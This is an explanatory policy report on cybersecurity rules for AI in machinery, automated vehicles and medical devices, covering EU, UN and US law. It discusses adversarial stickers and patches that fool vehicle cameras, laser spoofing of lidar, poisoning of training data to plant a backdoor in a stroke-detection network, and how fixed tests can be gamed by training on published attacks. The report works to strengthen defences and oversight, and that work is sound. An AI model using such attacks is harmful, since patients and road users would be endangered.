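A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act contains this rule, and the Omnibus has now added it to the AI Act. The manufacturer must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires in its declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance. A recital says that the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The rule therefore saves paperwork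 but shouldn't lower the level of security. It doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, such as whether a system still works in dusty air.

The shortcut has almost no direct use for these three product groups. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own cybersecurity rules. It does cover machinery, but Article 15 no longer applies to machinery directly, so manufacturers have no Article 15 duty that the shortcut could satisfy. The shortcut can still help manufacturers of stand-alone systems and of some other Section A products.

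Timing also limits the new AI Act provision. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) dates it to 2 August 2026, but the law firm Hannes Snellman lists the matching article of the Cyber Resilience Act as applicable only from 11 December 2027.

The Commission could give machinery manufacturers a similar shortcut in its delegated acts. Even without one, work done to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act can, according to the Act, help them meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption and on control systems, but they have to demonstrate the overlap themselves. A certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme would help more, because it can give a presumption of compliance with those two rules under the Machinery Regulation.

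### One camera, sold in 2027 and 2028

Suppose a company sells a camera that stops a robot when a person approaches. The camera contains a neural network that the company trained and then froze. The company first sells it in March 2027 and is still selling the same camera model in September 2028.

| | March 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation's general rules | Apply | Apply |
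| Notified body | Probably needed | Needed unless harmonised standards cover the camera |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only the duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Applies in full |
| AI-specific requirements | None | Those the Commission has added to the Machinery Regulation |

In March 2027, the notified body can ask how a printed patch would affect the camera, because the rule on control systems covers foreseeable attacks. But the company does not yet have to meet requirements written for AI, such as those on the quality of training data.

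The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full by September 2028. It applies to individual units, so every camera the company sells after 11 December 2027 has to comply, even though the model is older. The company must therefore have a way to fix flaws in a product it designed before the law applied.

The AI-specific requirements are harder to predict. Under the AI Act's grace period, a manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A manufacturer of medical AI could rely on this in September 2028. The camera company may not be able to, because the grace period applies to duties under the AI Act, and the camera's new duties will come from the Machinery Regulation.

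Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer may supply a product only if it meets the safety requirements in force. Unless the Commission includes a transition period in its delegated acts, the camera would have to meet the new requirements in September 2028, even if it hasn't changed. If the Commission copies the AI Act's grace period, the company could keep selling the old model for years.

The answer also depends on whether the camera is high-risk, since the new requirements will apply only to high-risk AI. The camera is clearly a safety component, but to count as high-risk it must also be legally required to undergo an outside assessment. The manufacturer of a frozen camera might one day be able to skip that assessment. According to a recital of the Omnibus, manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can still use this option, which suggests that the camera would stay high-risk.

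### Is the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay is that manufacturers can't yet know what they would have to do, because the standards that are supposed to turn Article 15's general wording into specific tests are late. The Omnibus adds that many countries have been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules, and that compliance has cost more than expected. It gives no figures for this. Still, a small camera company that had to comply without a standard might pay for the wrong tests and then have to test again.

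The argument against the delay is that attackers can act before the standards are ready. If the company sells 100 cameras a month from March 2027, it will have sold about 1,700 by August 2028, none of which had to meet AI-specific requirements. Some could still be protecting workers in 2043. A later start date also gives every manufacturer another year to sell a first unit and qualify for the AI Act's grace period.

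That grace period could discourage security improvements. A manufacturer that retrains its network to resist a newly published attack might significantly change the design and so lose its exemption. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. The Commission could remove this disincentive by stating in its guidelines that a change made only to improve security does not end the grace period.

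Until harmonised standards appear, machinery manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers who analysed the draft agreement on the Omnibus. To avoid liability, manufacturers must also consider the state of scientific knowledge, which now includes published attacks on robots.

From January 2027, manufacturers must account for foreseeable attacks on a machine's control system under the Machinery Regulation, which makes the delay for machinery easier to defend. Protection is weakest before the machine is built, especially during the collection of training data, where the regulation's wording is least clear and a backdoor is hardest to find later.

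The extra year will help only if the standards are ready by the end of it. The Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, and machinery manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act until they have their own. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, manufacturers will face the same uncertainty in August 2028 unless lawmakers postpone the duties a second time.

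## What must makers of automated vehicles show before approval?

In the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves a vehicle design before sale, carmakers must show that they manage cybersecurity risks. From about 30 January 2027, a new UN regulation will also require a safety case for self-driving cars. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a bill that would require a safety case was still in committee in June 2026. The UN's cybersecurity rules and the US bill deal mainly with intruders and false messages, so it is uncertain whether they cover a printed pattern that fools a camera.

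### An audit of the company and a check of the car

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles and trailers that have at least one electronic control unit. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. Under a 1958 treaty, countries that apply one of these regulations accept each other's approvals, so a carmaker doesn't need a separate approval in each country.

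The authority first checks that the manufacturer has a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding risks, dealing with them and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years until the last car of that type is off the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

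The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type of vehicle. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat listed in an annex, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. It must also manage risks from its suppliers and log data that help experts analyse attempted and successful attacks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out a listed threat or did too little testing.

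The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer's risk assessment rates as high. The manufacturer's ratings therefore influence what the authority tests. Suppose a car has 100 security measures, five of which don't work, and the authority tests ten. If it picks the ten at random, it has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If it tests only measures against high-rated risks, and the five faulty measures protect against risks that the manufacturer rated low, it will find none.

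The regulation does not limit the sample to high risks, so a careful authority would also test some that were rated low. A sticker on a stop sign would be a good choice, because analysts could disagree widely about its risk.

A lenient authority would be a problem for every country that accepts its approvals. Before its first approval, each authority must therefore tell the others how it assesses manufacturers and what minimum level it expects, and they can comment. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects UN vehicle documents, lists a further proposal from France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK to have the same authority certify the company and approve its cars, so that one body has all the information. One objection is that the certificate covers the entire company, but some manufacturers work with several authorities.

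Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, which has to protect updates from tampering and establish whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. These controls should stop an intruder from changing a perception threshold through a false update. They help less against data poisoning, because a genuine, correctly signed update can still contain a model with a backdoor.

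### Is a sticker a cyber threat?

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A false software update is clearly such a threat. A laser that overwrites a lidar's echoes probably is one, because it acts on an electronic sensor. But a sticker on a stop sign alters only the sign, and every component in the car still works as designed, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation doesn't cover it.

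An authority could reply that the attack exploits a weakness in the camera's software, and that manufacturers have to consider "other relevant threats" as well as the listed ones. The regulation's definitions and grounds for refusing approval don't mention AI or sensors, so they don't settle the question.

Changes to the threat list have mostly concerned communication. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records an amendment with better examples of spoofing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted source. In April 2026, the UK proposed additions that include spoofed messages, injected code, viruses and attempts to overload a system, none of which involves a sticker.

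The UK made its proposal because it wants manufacturers to tell robotaxi operators what security the operators' computers need. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but an operator that buys its cars is a customer, not a supplier. The new UN rules on automated driving allow such an operator to switch off the driving system remotely, so someone who breaks into the operator's computers might be able to stop many cars at once.

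A manufacturer's duties continue until the last car of a type is off the road, but a company that has gone out of business can't monitor attacks or send out fixes. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what should happen in that case and which authority would be responsible.

### The UN rules on automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is active. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules for these systems because the countries involved belong to different treaties. Both sets have the same technical requirements.

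UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the 1958 treaty's system of approvals. It covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the regulation on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, roughly a month after the vote, but the formal notice is more reliable.

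The other instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), 12 members voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It has no set date for binding manufacturers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides that it can't.

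Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the ADS's whole life. It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. It must then use the results in a safety case to demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and each car must record safety data.

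UNECE says that an automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent human. This standard could be useful against attacks on the system's perception. A human driver will normally stop at a stop sign with a small sticker or an invisible infrared pattern on it, so a car that drives on does worse than a human. A bin bag over the sign would fool most human drivers too, so the standard is less demanding in that case.

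The standard has this effect only if manufacturers and authorities include attacks in the comparison. The vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the global regulation treats cybersecurity as a duty for the vehicle's whole life, in line with Regulations 155 and 156. But NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions includes neither cybersecurity nor deliberate deception of sensors. Until authorities decide otherwise, a manufacturer could plausibly submit a safety case that covers fog and dirty lenses in detail but hardly addresses stickers meant to deceive sensors.

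Under draft guidance on the new rules, an ADS needs a way to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. According to a UK proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these instructions can come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. An attacker could forge a written sign, so a manufacturer whose ADS obeys such signs should explain in its safety case how the system recognises forgeries. The manufacturer could also leave the decision to a person, since the proposal allows remote intervention.

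The working group that wrote the first versions of the rules lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics these versions do not address. Both give attackers a way in. The group has another three years to work on amendments.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that a corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

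### Self-certification in the United States

An American carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and then sells it. No authority has to approve the design first, though NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), would keep this process but require manufacturers to develop a safety case for an automated driving system (ADS) before selling it.

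The safety case would have to support the claim that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the sensors, the backup systems, the conditions in which the ADS can drive, and the manufacturer's hazard analysis. The manufacturer would show the safety case to NHTSA only on request. By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a safety standard that requires a safety case for every version of an ADS.

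The bill also requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity plan, with a written policy for detecting and responding to attacks and processes for assessing, preventing and correcting "reasonably foreseeable" cyber risks to safety. The bill refers to cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. An attacker who puts up a sticker does not intrude into the car or send it a command, so the plan might not cover this attack.

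Elsewhere, the bill requires an ADS to respond to any object "likely to be present" on the roads where it drives. A manufacturer could argue that this excludes a sticker nobody has used yet. The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It requires the manufacturer to explain how it meets the competencies in paragraph 5, but that paragraph is about a report to Congress, and the list that includes the cybersecurity plan is in paragraph 4.

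A manufacturer would have to report crashes in which, for example, someone is killed or seriously injured, an airbag deploys or a vehicle is towed. If a laser attack makes a robotaxi stop for a wall that isn't there but doesn't cause a crash, the manufacturer would not have to report it. Regulators could then miss a series of attacks until one caused a crash.

On 10 February 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for the bill and unions had resisted it.

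The bill then stalled in the full Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 June, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the committee had not reached bipartisan agreement, although its leaders still hoped to include the bill in a larger transport package. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

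Legislation on automated lorries has made more progress. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require a safety case for automated lorries and buses. The manufacturer would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also require a study of cybersecurity risks from advanced transport technology.

US regulators also plan federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and is collecting comments until July 2027. A notice on GlobalAutoRegs mentions possible chapters on safety cases and safety management systems.

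| | UN Regulation 155 | UN Regulation 185 | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Those with an electronic control unit | Those with an ADS | Those with an ADS |
| Main evidence | Certified management system and risk assessment | Safety management system and safety case | Safety case with a cybersecurity plan |
| Who must examine it before sale | Approval authority | Approval authority | Nobody |
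| Status | In force | Due about 30 January 2027 | In committee as of June 2026 |

### Cars that still need a driver

Engineers divide driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and asks a person to take over when necessary. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within the conditions it was built for, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The SELF DRIVE Act covers Levels 3 to 5, so it leaves out Level 2 systems that many people already use, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

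Brooks (2026), director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that this would write a "Level 2 Loophole" into federal law. He argued that Level 2 and Level 3 are similar because both require a person to be ready to take over within seconds. He added that Level 2 cars have been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than cars at all higher levels combined.

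The number of deaths is a good reason to regulate Level 2 cars, but it does not show that each one is more dangerous. If there are a thousand times as many of them and each is a hundred times safer, they will still be involved in ten times as many deaths.

The case for leaving them out depends on a human driver who is paying attention and can correct the car's mistakes. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic lawmaker asked for federal action on the misuse of Tesla's systems in September 2026. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention. Even an attentive driver may be too slow to keep the car in its lane when someone has put patches on the road.

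UN Regulation No. 171 sets safety requirements for Level 2 systems (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Manufacturers must demonstrate their safety management system to the authority every three years and report every year on how their Level 2 systems operate. Regulation 155 also applies to cars with these systems because it covers vehicles at every level of automation.

Requiring a cybersecurity plan for every connected car, including Level 2 cars, is the better approach to security. An intruder who gets in through a phone app can do as much harm in a Level 2 car as in a robotaxi, and there are many more Level 2 cars to attack. Congress could require these plans and still leave Level 2 out of the safety case requirement.

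### A fixed test or an argued case

Traditional vehicle rules set tests with a clear pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Associations of carmakers and their suppliers welcomed this approach because it leaves room for innovation. The approach also suits the technology, because a slow delivery van in one town and a robotaxi on a motorway need very different tests.

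Fixed tests have another weakness when they cover attacks. If an authority tests every car with the same 50 published stickers, a carmaker can train its network on those 50 and pass without resisting any others. In a safety case, the carmaker can instead cite a protection, such as a map, that works against any sticker.

Critics object that the argument comes from the company that wants to sell the car. Brooks compared the US bill's safety case to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in". He was speaking about a draft in January, and the version introduced in February addresses some of his other complaints, for example by specifying that states keep their powers over traffic law, insurance and vehicle registration. But manufacturers would still not have to submit the safety case, and a state could not ban the sale of an ADS that has one.

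An argued case is also harder to enforce. In *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley points out that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and that courts apply this strictly. The SELF DRIVE Act uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA decided that a car did not respond appropriately to altered signs, the manufacturer could dispute that much more easily than it could dispute failing a test with a numerical limit.

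The criticism applies much more strongly to the US bill than to the UN regulation. Under Regulation 185, an authority must assess the safety case before it grants approval. It can also run confirmatory tests, and under the draft guidance it can choose scenarios that challenge the manufacturer's claims, including some outside the conditions the ADS was designed for. An assessor could therefore put a sticker on a sign that the manufacturer has never seen. Such a surprise test avoids the main weakness of a fixed one, because the manufacturer can't train the network to pass it.

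Authorities can also keep some fixed tests as a minimum. The EU regulation on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex. A car that fails a simple test with a well-known sticker attack should not get approval, however good its safety case is.

Reviewers need the right skills to assess safety cases. Regulation 155 requires authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. To judge a claim about perception, an authority also needs someone who can attack a neural network. Without that expertise, it can't determine whether the car will stop at a stop sign, only whether the manufacturer's argument is consistent.

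## What do regulators demand of medical devices that contain AI?

In the United States, the maker of a new connected medical device must plan for security flaws, supply patches and list the device's software. The FDA can keep a device off the market if its security is inadequate. These rules apply whether or not the device contains AI, and the FDA's advice on attacks specific to AI is still a draft. EU law also requires protection against intruders, but in more general terms.

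### What counts as a cyber device

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, defines a "cyber device" as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

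The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. Under its guidance of 3 February 2026, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, a device with Bluetooth or a USB port has this ability, even if the maker never meant it to go online. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that companies whose product has only a USB port are often surprised by how much the FDA asks of them.

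Software that is not legally a medical device falls outside section 524B. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans is one, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even though patients may ask it about their medicines.

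Devices already on the market come under section 524B only when their maker submits something new, such as a major modification. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *From Vulnerability to Violation* that the section makes no exception for old designs that can't receive patches. A maker that wants to improve such a device may have to redesign it first, which is a reason to leave it unchanged.

### Plans, patches and a list of software

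The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the maker publishes it with advice or a fix.

The maker must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as its update server, are secure. It must release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that it can justify, and patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

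The law sets no deadline in days for either kind of patch. The FDA expects the regular cycle to depend on risk, so a surgical robot will generally need faster patching than a thermometer. But the FDA adds that an intruder might use the thermometer to reach other equipment.

Finally, the maker must supply a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

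All these duties fall on the maker. It must make a patch available, but section 524B does not require a hospital to install it.

### What binds and what is only recommended

The February guidance is final but not binding. A maker can ignore its recommendations if it meets the law in another way, but it must still convince the FDA that the device is safe, effective and reasonably secure.

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Matching the older device's security may not be enough. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the maker can't supply adequate data, the FDA would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to the older product.

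The rules on quality management are binding. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. The FDA's new regulation on these systems took effect on 2 February 2026, the day before the guidance came out. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires makers to manage risks and check that their software does its job. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the new guidance mainly updates the June 2025 version to match this regulation.

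Records that a maker must keep anyway can serve as evidence of security. The FDA recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety one, because nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. In the security assessment, the maker judges how easily someone could exploit a flaw. If a hired tester managed to exploit it, the FDA expects that attackers will find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

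### What the maker of a stroke tool would submit

Suppose a company develops a neural network that checks head CT scans for signs of stroke. The software runs on a server in each hospital, moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue and sends an alert to a specialist's phone. The company sends updates over the internet, so the software is a cyber device. Its security file might contain the following.

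| Item | Content for the stroke tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacks on the scans, the alerts, the update server and the training data | Recommended |
| Security risk assessment | How easy and how harmful each attack is, before and after protection | Recommended |
| Software bill of materials | Operating system, image library, machine learning library and other components | Required |
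| Component support and known flaws | When support for each component ends, and the risk from each known flaw | Recommended |
| Assessment of unfixed bugs | Whether an attacker could exploit them | Recommended |
| Traceability | Links from each threat to a protection and a test | Recommended |
| Measures | How quickly the company patched earlier products | Recommended |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and explanations of connections, updates and possible attacks | Recommended |
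| Test reports | Evidence that the protections work, and results of trial break-ins | Recommended |
| Labelling | Secure settings, network connections and the end of support | Mostly recommended |
| Plan for flaws after sale | Who looks for flaws, and how patches reach hospitals | Required |

The FDA recommends that the threat model assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or repeat data. An attacker might erase a bleed from a scan, stop the scan from reaching the tool or send a healthy patient's old scan in its place. Digital signatures would help, but another company makes the scanner. If the scanner can't sign its images, the stroke company has to find another protection or tell the hospital clearly about the remaining risk.

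Unfixed bugs need to be reassessed for similar reasons. Suppose the program crashes on a kind of damaged file that turns up once in 50,000 scans. A hospital that does 40 head scans a day would see a crash about once every three and a half years, so engineers might reasonably leave the bug unfixed. But an attacker could send such a file every minute and keep the tool out of action all day.

The FDA asks for at least four kinds of architecture view. These cover the whole system, the path updates take from the company to the device, particular uses such as sending an alert, and attacks that could hurt many people at once (the multi-patient harm view).

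The obvious danger for the stroke tool is a false update that stops it from flagging any scans. If 200 hospitals use the tool and each normally has two flagged scans a day, 400 patients a day would lose their place at the front of the queue. A single hospital has no flagged scans on about 14 per cent of days by chance, so its staff might not notice. The company would notice much sooner if it counted alerts centrally, because the 200 hospitals together normally produce about 17 an hour. This safeguard would be cheap, though the count would have to leave out patients' details and an attacker could try to forge it.

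The FDA recommends that test reports include penetration tests, with details of who did them, how long they took and how independent the testers were. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants the firm's original report, not the manufacturer's summary. It also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds the device large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. These are good tests of ordinary software, but the list does not mention adversarial images, which are well-formed files. A manufacturer could therefore complete every listed test without trying to fool the neural network.

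### The AI threats in the FDA's draft

The FDA addressed attacks of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft it published in January 2025 and labels "not for implementation" on its website. On 2 October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that a final version was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

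Hogan Lovells lists the threats that the draft links to AI. An attacker could make the stroke tool miss a bleed by poisoning its training data, or by altering a scan to evade the model. They could also make the model worse for one group of patients, for example by mislabelling scans of older people. More subtly, they could cause overfitting, where the model fits its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new patients. Performance drift usually happens because scanners and patients change, but an attacker could also cause it by changing the data the tool receives.

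Data leakage and model inversion mainly threaten privacy, since an attacker could recover information about the patients in the training data. Model stealing threatens the company's business, but it can also endanger patients, because a copy of the network makes it easier to develop altered scans.

The defences in the draft include training on manipulated inputs, checks on incoming data and cryptographic hashes of the training data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would show that someone changed 200 scans after the company collected them, but not that a technician had mislabelled them beforehand.

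The draft isn't binding, but it already seems to influence reviews. The law firm Hogan Lovells has seen a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI, including data poisoning, though it sees only its own clients' submissions. The FDA has also recognised a report by AAMI, a US association for medical technology, that describes 15 types of threat to machine learning devices. More questions don't necessarily make devices safer, but companies may well have to answer questions about data poisoning before the draft is final.

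The FDA will probably issue separate guidance on medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks before and after sale (FDA, 2026).

### Changing the model after approval

A company that retrains its stroke tool on new scans might normally need a new submission each time. A predetermined change control plan lets it get the FDA's agreement in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods and tests the company will use, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. The company can then release updates that stay within the plan without a new submission. The final guidance on these plans for AI devices is dated 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

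Suppose the company's plan lets it retrain the network every six months on scans from its customers. The company may release the new version if that version detects at least as many strokes as the current one on a fixed set of test scans, with a margin of one percentage point. This is convenient for the company and good for patients if the new scans improve the tool.

The plan also gives attackers a regular opportunity to poison the training data. According to Abtahi and colleagues, a few hundred poisoned scans can be enough to create a backdoor. A single hospital could supply that many, and the agreed test would probably miss the backdoor.

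The margin also lets small declines add up if the company compares each version only with the one before. A tool that starts by detecting 94 per cent of strokes could lose one percentage point at every update and fall to 86 per cent after four years without breaking the plan. Out of 1,000 strokes, it would then miss 140 instead of 60. Someone who controlled part of the training data could cause this decline deliberately. The company can prevent it by comparing each new version with the one the FDA authorised.

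The FDA's February guidance does not help much here. When a change to a cyber device needs a submission, the amount of security paperwork depends on the kind of change. New encryption calls for the full set of documents. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect security if the software's structure and connections stay the same. For such a change, it recommends only that the maker refer to its earlier plan, say whether there are any critical flaws, and supply a list of software.

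A retrained network fits that description, since only its stored numbers have changed. None of those three items would reveal a backdoor. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer could still ask where the new scans came from. The change control plan would be a better place to settle this. It could require the company to record the source of every scan, limit how many come from one hospital, and keep the test scans away from the people who collect the training data. If no hospital could supply more than 50 scans per update, an attacker who needed 250 would have to compromise five hospitals or wait for several updates.

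### Security in EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets binding security requirements. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, which includes managing risks to information security. They must protect a device "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. They must also tell hospitals what hardware, network and security measures the software needs.

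The regulation doesn't require a software bill of materials or a regular patch cycle. Official guidance from 2019 explains how to apply the regulation's security rules, but like the FDA's guidance, it isn't binding. The regulation requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the maker of the stroke tool would have to convince a notified body that the tool complies. The maker could reuse much of its FDA file, including the threat model and test reports.

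An intruder who alters a scan on the hospital's network has not necessarily entered the stroke tool, so it is again unclear whether this counts as unauthorised access. The maker still can't ignore the network, because it must also reduce risks from the device's interaction with its IT environment. In August 2028, the AI Act will add explicit duties on data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to the section of the AI Act's annex that now contains machinery. Most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly. Makers' associations have long complained about having to follow two overlapping laws. The objection to the move is that protection against poisoned data would depend on later rules under device law, which the Commission might delay or write weakly.

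The proposal would also require makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Makers must now report serious incidents, which are those that harmed or could have harmed a patient. An attacker who breaks into a stroke tool and only copies data may not cause such an incident, but another attacker could use the same flaw to switch the tool off.

### Does approval slow down security fixes?

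Makers often argue that slow or unclear regulation harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), for example, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools. The Chamber is talking about new products, but the argument seems even stronger for security fixes, because attackers can use a publicly known flaw while the fix is under review. Morgan Lewis notes that some software changes may require a new submission, and that poor security documents can delay the FDA's decision.

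The FDA has told makers for years that it doesn't usually need to review a change whose only purpose is to strengthen security. Section 524B goes further and makes it illegal for a maker not to release required patches. The complaint that patches have to wait for FDA review is therefore weak for an ordinary flaw in the stroke tool's image library.

It is stronger when the flaw is in the network. Retraining the stroke tool to resist altered scans may make it miss more strokes on clean ones, which is a good reason to check the change. Suppose the company needs 60 days to retrain and test the network, the FDA takes 90 days to review it, and hospitals take 120 days to install it. Patients wait 270 days, and the review accounts for a third of that time. A change control plan that allowed retraining against new attacks would remove those 90 days, but the agreed tests would still have to catch any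 loss of accuracy.

Hospitals cause the longest delay in this example. The FDA asks makers to measure how long they take to produce a patch and, to the extent they know it, how long the patch takes to reach every device in use. If makers published these figures, it would be much easier to tell whether faster reviews would help.

Makers can also be slow to fix security flaws even when they aren't waiting for a regulator. Morgan Lewis describes a case against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. A whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored security flaws in its products while selling them to US government agencies, and the company settled. The case relied on the older quality rules, not section 524B. A settlement does not prove the allegations, but the alleged delay was not caused by waiting for approval.

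Until a fix arrives, a hospital can often reduce the risk itself. It could put the stroke tool on a separate part of its network, or disconnect it and, if it has enough radiologists, have one of them look briefly at every head scan as it arrives.

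## Why do governments restrict foreign-made vehicles and devices on security grounds?

A manufacturer that can update a product remotely may also be able to disable it or collect data from it, and a foreign government may be able to order the manufacturer to do so. For this reason, the United States is banning new cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology, starting with model year 2027. In 2025, a Norwegian test found that a Chinese manufacturer had enough access to stop one of its buses, but found no evidence that the manufacturer intended to. Some new European buses have similar update systems, so buying from a friendlier country removes only part of the risk.

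### When the manufacturer holds the key

The digital signature on a car's updates doesn't protect against the manufacturer, because it holds the secret key used to sign them. If the company signs an update that stops the motor from starting, every car will accept it as genuine. A government that can give the company orders could therefore disable the cars without finding a flaw in them.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Connected Vehicles* that Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence and security services, so a carmaker or parts supplier could be forced to hand over sensitive data or give its government access to American cars. The same concern applies to other connected products, such as the Contec patient monitors that could download and run unchecked files.

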